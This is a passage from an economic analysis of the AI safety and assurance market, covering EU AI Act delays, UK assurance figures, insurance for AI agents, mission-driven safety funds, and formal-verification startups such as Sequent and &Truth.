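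AI developers also offer AI that finds faults in ordinary software, which could threaten the large security vendors more than the startups. So far, the developers and large vendors are mostly working together. CrowdStrike is a partner in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations a restricted model to secure their software. It is also a partner in a similar OpenAI programme. In the quarter to July 2026, CrowdStrike added a record $333 million in recurring revenue, 51% more than a year earlier.

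Palo Alto Networks also reported strong growth in 2026, with quarterly revenue up 31% to $3 billion. Without CyberArk and Chronosphere, two companies it had acquired, revenue would have grown by about 14%. Its chief executive said that recent advances in AI had made cybersecurity more urgent.

These results suggest that developers haven't yet taken much business from the largest vendors, but provide little evidence about startups. Investment in standalone guardrail companies may have fallen because free safeguards were replacing them. But vendors had also just bought several of these companies, including Lakera and Prompt Security, and the acquired companies no longer needed to raise money from investors.

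## How rules, insurers and mission-driven funds changed demand and supply

A business can usually decide whether the free filter that comes with its AI model is good enough. It has less choice if a law requires documented tests, or if no insurer will cover an untested AI agent. Changes like these come from outside the market for safety tools, so they can help show whether that market lacks customers or capital. Sales should rise after a new rule if it lacks customers, and after new funding if it lacks capital.

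### The postponed EU rules

The EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan, to manage risks, check their data, keep technical records and arrange human oversight. Many companies faced an August 2026 deadline to comply, which gave them a reason to buy evaluation tools. In late July, about a week before the deadline, the EU postponed it. The National Law Review and Modulos' *EU AI Act Omnibus Published* (2026) list the new dates.

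| Type of high-risk system | Old date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as software for hiring or lending | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 | 16 months |
| AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 | 12 months |

Suppose a startup expected 20 banks to start paying €200,000 a year each for bias tests in August 2026. If ten of them wait until December 2027, the startup loses about €2.7 million in sales. It can then quickly run short of capital if its investors decide not to support it for another 16 months.

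People in the industry disagree about how much the delay has reduced demand. In January 2026, when the delay was still only a proposal, *What the EU AI Act delay means for the industry* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that it was slowing companies' spending on compliance and unsettling the new profession of AI governance. PYMNTS's *EU Slows AI Act Rollout While Industry Calls for Clarity Over Leniency* reported that Kid Parchariyanon, who runs the venture firm SeaX Ventures, said shifting timelines slow startups' hiring, partnerships and large deployments. Parchariyanon was talking about startups in general, not makers of safety tools.

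In *The EU AI Act deadline moved, vendor questionnaires will not*, Sharma expects demand to hold up better because corporate buyers will keep asking AI vendors for evidence whatever the legal deadline. Modulos, which sells software for managing AI compliance, argues that customers should start now because the new dates are fixed. The European Commission had wanted to tie the dates to the readiness of technical standards, but the final law dropped that condition. Sharma also runs a company in the field, so both benefit if customers don't wait.

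None of them gives figures for lost contracts, hiring or funding, and nobody seems to have published any. New Market Pitch counted fewer safety rounds in early 2026, soon after the Commission proposed the delay, but this is only weak evidence of an effect. The amount invested was still well above its level a year earlier, and many of the companies sell security products that customers buy for other reasons.

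Researchers could use the delay to compare funding for tools that test hiring and lending software with funding for prompt-injection filters, in a study modeled on the one of clean-energy startups around the 2010 Senate election. The comparison should start in November 2025 rather than July 2026, because investors had seen the change coming for months by July.

More capital would not have solved every supply problem, because even a well-funded assessor with willing customers might have been unable to sell official assessments. The TIC Council, which represents independent assessors, told Euronews (2025) that many EU countries had missed the August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities that enforce the law. Assessors couldn't get the official status they needed until countries named these authorities. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) also lists missing standards, guidance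 and compliance tools among the problems.

The same amendment gave some companies a new reason to buy safeguards. Since December 2, 2026, it has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. If a system could foreseeably produce such material, its provider needs reasonable safeguards, such as content filters and abuse detection. The fine can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban is a good test of demand for guardrails, which investors had stopped funding, but it is too new for any sales figures.

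The amendment did not change the main duties that general-purpose model developers have had since August 2025. The postponement therefore tests demand from businesses such as banks and recruiters, and has little bearing on whether frontier developers would buy tests for dangerous abilities.

### Britain's market without a general AI law

Britain has relied mainly on its existing regulators, so its figures give some idea of demand without a law like the EU's. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a report by the government's technology department, DSIT, estimated that 524 firms in the UK supplied AI assurance, which covers advice and training as well as technical tests. They employed 12,572 people and contributed £1.01 billion in gross value added, which is roughly sales minus the cost of bought-in goods and services.

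Only 84 of the 524 firms specialised in AI assurance, and they contributed £360 million. Another 225 developed AI, 182 were diversified firms and 33 were AI users with in-house assurance. An earlier government study had found 17 specialists. Some of the fivefold rise may come from differences in how the two studies counted, but it still suggests that people were able to start such companies.

DSIT estimated that customers might spend £1.08 billion to £5.05 billion more than the industry's sales. This figure measures possible demand, not orders that suppliers turned away. In its research, DSIT attributed the gap partly to customers who didn't understand the risks, the rules or what assurance could do for them. In a survey of 1,347 business leaders, 94% were familiar with performance testing but only 35% with red teaming. A startup that sells red teaming may have to spend much of its first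 sales meeting explaining what it is.

This evidence suggests a shortage of customers, but it also shows that the shortage can change. Some British buyers looked to foreign laws, including the EU's AI Act and New York's law on bias audits, when seeking assurance. A delay to EU rules could therefore reduce assurance sales in Britain. Nobody can check this yet, because techUK, an industry association, was still quoting the 2024 figures in 2026.

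Forecasts of the AI assurance market are no substitute for a new count, because an investor who relied on them would be betting mostly on their assumptions. In November 2024, DSIT estimated that the market could reach £6.53 billion by 2035. Ten months later, its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) forecast £18.8 billion for the same year, assuming that barriers to AI adoption would fall. Social Market Foundation's *Assuring growth* (2024) forecast a worldwide market of $276 billion by 2030, but acknowledged that regulation and demand were uncertain.

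Over the same period, the number of UK firms selling AI security rose 68% in a year, according to a chart of government data in AI Shield Daily (2026). The number of cybersecurity firms of all kinds rose 20%, to 2,603, according to DSIT's *Cyber security sectoral analysis 2026* (2026). These figures count firms, not sales, and an established vendor that adds one AI product may count as a new supplier. Still, companies evidently saw a market for AI security in the UK without a law like the EU's.

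### How an insurer could make companies test

Suppose an airline wants insurance for an AI agent that issues refunds. The insurer begins by asking what the agent can do, such as how much it can pay out without a person's approval. It then requires an independent test against an agreed standard, in which testers try to trick the agent and record how often it makes a wrong payment. The insurer combines the result with data on past claims to estimate the chance of a loss, and sets a price:

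premium = yearly chance of a loss × average insured loss + costs and profit

If the insurer thinks an untested agent has a 4% chance each year of causing a $5 million loss, the expected loss is $200,000 a year. With $60,000 for costs and profit, the premium is $260,000. If the airline fixes weaknesses that the test finds and the insurer then halves its estimate of the chance, the premium falls to $160,000, so a $50,000 test pays for itself within a year.

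The policy can also influence what the airline does afterwards. The insurer might make the airline pay the first $250,000 of any loss, require a new test whenever the airline changes the underlying model, and refuse a claim if the airline had switched off a safeguard. Each claim helps the insurer estimate the next customer's risk more accurately.

But an airline that understood the risk would have bought the test anyway, because fixing the weaknesses reduces its own expected losses by the same $100,000. Insurance increases demand for testing mainly when a company underestimates a danger or would not have to pay for most of the harm.

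### When insurance reduces harm

Insurance can also make companies careless because someone else pays for their accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh moral hazard, so that insurance reduces harm overall. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that combines standards for AI agents with insurance, but AIUC did not fund the research.

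Trout sets two conditions. Something must already be making companies take too little care, and the insurer must be able and willing to correct it.

Frontier developers seem to meet the first condition. An accident could cost more than a developer owns, so the developer would go bankrupt before paying for all the harm. Developers are also racing for market share, and many have confident founders who may underestimate rare disasters. Safety research is expensive to begin and benefits competitors who didn't pay for it.

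Insurance could make the test in the earlier example more valuable to the developer. That test cut the yearly chance of a $10 billion accident from 2% to 1% but was worth only $5 million a year to the developer. If the law made the developer liable for all the harm and required it to carry $5 billion of insurance, the same test would reduce the insurer's expected loss by $50 million a year. If the insurer passed most of that saving on to the developer, the developer could pay a testing company several times as much as before.

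The second condition is harder to meet. Insurers that compete for customers may set prices too low, or accept a completed checklist instead of a serious test. Rare disasters are also hard to price. An insurer that can't tell whether the annual chance of a $5 billion claim is 2% or 0.2% doesn't know whether to expect losses of $100 million or $10 million a year. Trout looks for precedents in insurance against nuclear accidents, terrorism, pandemics and cyberattacks.

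Trout therefore recommends a narrow law requiring a few major developers to insure against catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude, preferably through one specialised insurer that they own together. A developer couldn't use an insurer that it alone owned, since it would then be judging itself. Trout doesn't expect such an arrangement to appear without legislation. No such requirement exists yet, so its effect on sales of safety tools is unknown.

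For small risks and faulty products, Trout expects insurance to make much less difference, because customers already avoid sellers whose products let them down.

### What insurers sell in 2026

The insurance now on sale mostly covers the smaller risks. AIUC has raised $40 million for its standard and the insurance behind it (Neely, 2026, *AIUC $40m*). AIUC's premiums reflect problems such as data leaks, false answers and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its rules). These problems mostly harm the companies that use agents and their customers, and Trout's own analysis predicts a weaker effect for such losses. Neely argues that a company won't be able to deploy an agent that no one will insure, but that is true only if its customers insist on insurance.

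Established insurers are moving in different directions. CFC added explicit AI cover to its intellectual property policy in September 2026, after its rival Beazley made a similar move (McGee, 2026, *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*). This was the latest step in a plan CFC announced in June (Recamara, 2026, *CFC adds affirmative AI cover to its IP policy*). The same month, Allen (2026, *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*) warned that insurers were withdrawing from AI and proposed four policy changes to build a market.

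Most of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in policies that weren't designed to cover them, according to an industry report described in *What the Gemini and Claude hacking incidents mean for cyber insurers* (Recamara, 2026). *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that many policies don't mention AI at all, which could lead to disputes over claims. An insurer that covers agents unintentionally hasn't charged for the risk, so it has no charge to reduce for customers who test their agents.

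That may change as agents start making purchases and payments on their own. The broker Lockton has warned that such transactions could lead insurers to assess and price risks differently (Snape, 2026, *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight*). There seem to be no public figures on how many insurers require AI tests, how much a good result lowers the premium, or how much testing companies have earned from such tests. AIUC's $40 million is evidence that investors expect this market to grow, but it doesn't show that the market has grown.

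### Funds that look for safety companies

The Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund (SAIF) invests in young companies whose products make AI safer or more secure. Its founder, Geoff Ralston, was president of Y Combinator from 2019 to 2022. In *How profits can drive AI safety*, Ralston argues that safety makes people willing to use a technology, so companies can make money by providing that safety. People board planes without hesitation because of decades of safety work, and businesses rely on the internet because a $300 billion cybersecurity industry sells them protection.

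Cybersecurity is a better comparison for investors than aviation. Regulators require much of the safety work in aviation, so that example supports the case for rules at least as much as the case for markets.

Ralston names three of SAIF's investments:

| Company | What it offers | Who might pay |
|---|---|---|
| Lucid Computing | Proof of where an AI model is running | Businesses that must keep data in a particular region |
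| AIUC | Standards and insurance for AI agents | Companies that sell or use agents |
| Chimera Cybersecurity | AI that defends against digital attacks | Small businesses |

SAIF has also backed companies working on biological threats, identity checks, fact verification and data-centre security. Ralston doesn't give the fund's size or mention any exits, so its results can't yet show whether investing in safety is profitable.

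Lucid Computing and AIUC, both supported by the mission-driven fund SAIF, have raised substantial sums, so at least some companies with such support could find more capital. Nobody knows whether ordinary funds would have backed them without SAIF. Lucid Computing, which has 15 employees, closed a $13 million seed round on November 4, 2026, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Lucid Computing's $13M Bet* (2026). The company uses evidence from the hardware to show where a model ran, rather than relying on a promise in a cloud contract that it will run only in the EU.

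Lucid Computing's prospects depend on whether regulators or buyers start demanding proof of location. Investors have funded the company ahead of that demand, so if its sales stay low until a rule requires such proof and then rise, that will show it lacked customers rather than money.

A common worry about such funds is that the need for profit pulls founders towards whatever sells. SAIF's three named investments give this some support. They mainly serve businesses that want to protect themselves, and Chimera uses AI to stop ordinary attacks instead of securing AI systems. Ralston partly agrees with the worry, as he thinks purely profit-driven companies are unlikely to solve the gravest dangers, such as AI systems that threaten humanity's existence or make authoritarian rule permanent. He thinks these call for public investment and international cooperation.

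A mission-driven fund can accept lower returns than an ordinary one, but if it wants its money back, the companies it funds still need customers or an acquirer. This is true even when investors say they are enthusiastic about responsible AI.

### Two companies that prove code safe

Sequent and &Truth each raised a funding round in late 2026. They had similar aims but very different amounts of evidence that customers would pay. Both use AI for formal verification, which means proving mathematically that software obeys a set of rules. An ordinary test might try a thousand withdrawals from a bank account, while a proof can show that no withdrawal, in any order or amount, will ever exceed the balance.

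| | Sequent | &Truth |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | $2.2 million, November 2026 | $70 million, October 2026 |
| Named investors | Frachtis and Metaplanet, which co-led the round | None |
| First market | Programs that run on blockchains | Not announced |
| Paying customer | Curve, a cryptocurrency exchange | None announced |
| Software that checks the proofs | HOL4 | Lean |

Metaplanet is the investment firm of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who led an early funding round for Anthropic. In *London startup Sequent raises $2.2M to mathematically prove code safe*, Dina (2026) traces Sequent's origin to 2021, when its chief executive, Charles Cooper, accidentally introduced a flaw into a tool that developers use to build blockchain programs. Two years later, attackers used the flaw to take more than $60 million from Curve and other projects. Ramana Kumar, a former safety researcher at Google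 DeepMind, offered to help prove the tool correct, and he and Cooper started Sequent.

Sequent's customers write their rules in plain language, AI searches for a proof, and HOL4, which contains no AI, checks every step. Curve has an obvious reason to pay for this, since it has already seen what a flaw can cost. Tech.eu's *Anthropic backer Jaan Tallinn backs Sequent* (2026) confirms that Sequent is focusing on blockchain programs first.

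&Truth raised almost 32 times as much without a product on sale. TrustList's *&Truth raises $70m seed to prove code safe with AI-built proofs* describes &Truth's founders as a Stanford professor, a computer scientist from the National University of Singapore and a former managing director at the investment firm Citadel. The company says AI already makes writing proofs 100 times faster and that its own software makes it another 100 times faster. If both claims are true, a proof that once took a 2,000-hour working year to write would take 12 minutes.

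&Truth wants to cover many programming languages, which costs more, and Sequent may have asked for less, so the difference in funding doesn't mean that investors judged Sequent to be the worse business. &Truth's round shows that investors will put large sums into a safety-related company before it has customers, which counts against the idea that they overlook the whole field. It also fits the surveys in which investors ranked founders as the most important factor. &Truth attributes the money to leaders in AI safety and venture capital but doesn't name them, so it's unclear how much came from people who cared mainly about the mission.

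A technical change may explain these funding rounds better than any new rule or fund. Proofs used to take specialists months or years. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties in the code of 123 open-source libraries. SiliconANGLE's *Pramaana Labs raises $27M to make AI prove its answers* (2026) covered an earlier round, in June, for a startup that checks AI's answers against the rules of fields such as tax and medicine. As proofs become cheaper, more customers can afford them, even if their fear of faulty software hasn't changed.

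A proof covers only the rules that someone wrote down. Kim (2026) points out in *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate Formal Software Verification* that it can't show that the rules capture everything users need. An exchange could prove that nobody can withdraw more than a set limit but forget to restrict who can change the limit. A proof about a program also doesn't show that the AI agent using it will behave well.

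At Sequent, a former DeepMind safety researcher now protects cryptocurrency deposits, which can be seen as profit redirecting safety work. But Cooper argues that banks and governments will also need this protection as AI makes their old code easier to attack. If he is right, a narrow product that sells could pay for a broader one. &Truth, a public benefit corporation, plans to give away its basic libraries, so others would benefit even if the company never earned much from them.

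### Paying for work that has no customer

Grants can pay for safety work that would never repay an investor. The UK government's AI Assurance Innovation Fund has £11 million for new ways to test and assure highly capable AI, including research, prototypes and pilot projects. DSIT announced it in September 2025 and planned to take the first applications in spring 2026. OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) listed it as active in July 2026, but there don't seem to be any published results.

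techUK describes the case for the fund by saying assurance firms have weak market incentives to invest and know much less about AI systems than developers do. The £11 million is about 1% of the lowest estimate of the British demand gap and far less than METR alone raised in six months of 2026.

A grant usually pays to develop a tool, but a customer still has to pay to use it. Early public funding didn't solve this problem for clean-energy startups. A government that wants a test to stay in use may do better to buy the test than to fund its development. The test for the $10 billion accident was worth $100 million a year to society but only $5 million a year to the developer. If a testing company needed $10 million a year to run it, the developer would refuse to pay, but a government could pay the full price and the public would still be far better off.

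Public money can also help buyers tell a thorough test from a superficial one. DSIT found that the quality of assurance on sale was unclear, and cited research suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm. It is setting up a group to write a code of ethics and define the skills assessors need, with professional certification to come later. These steps could make it easier for careful testing companies to charge more than careless ones.

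Lack of access may be harder to fix with money. DSIT reports that companies often won't give assessors the information they need, because they want to protect trade secrets or don't see the risk. A grant could pay a startup to develop a test for a frontier model, but the startup would still need the developer's permission to run it on an unreleased version.
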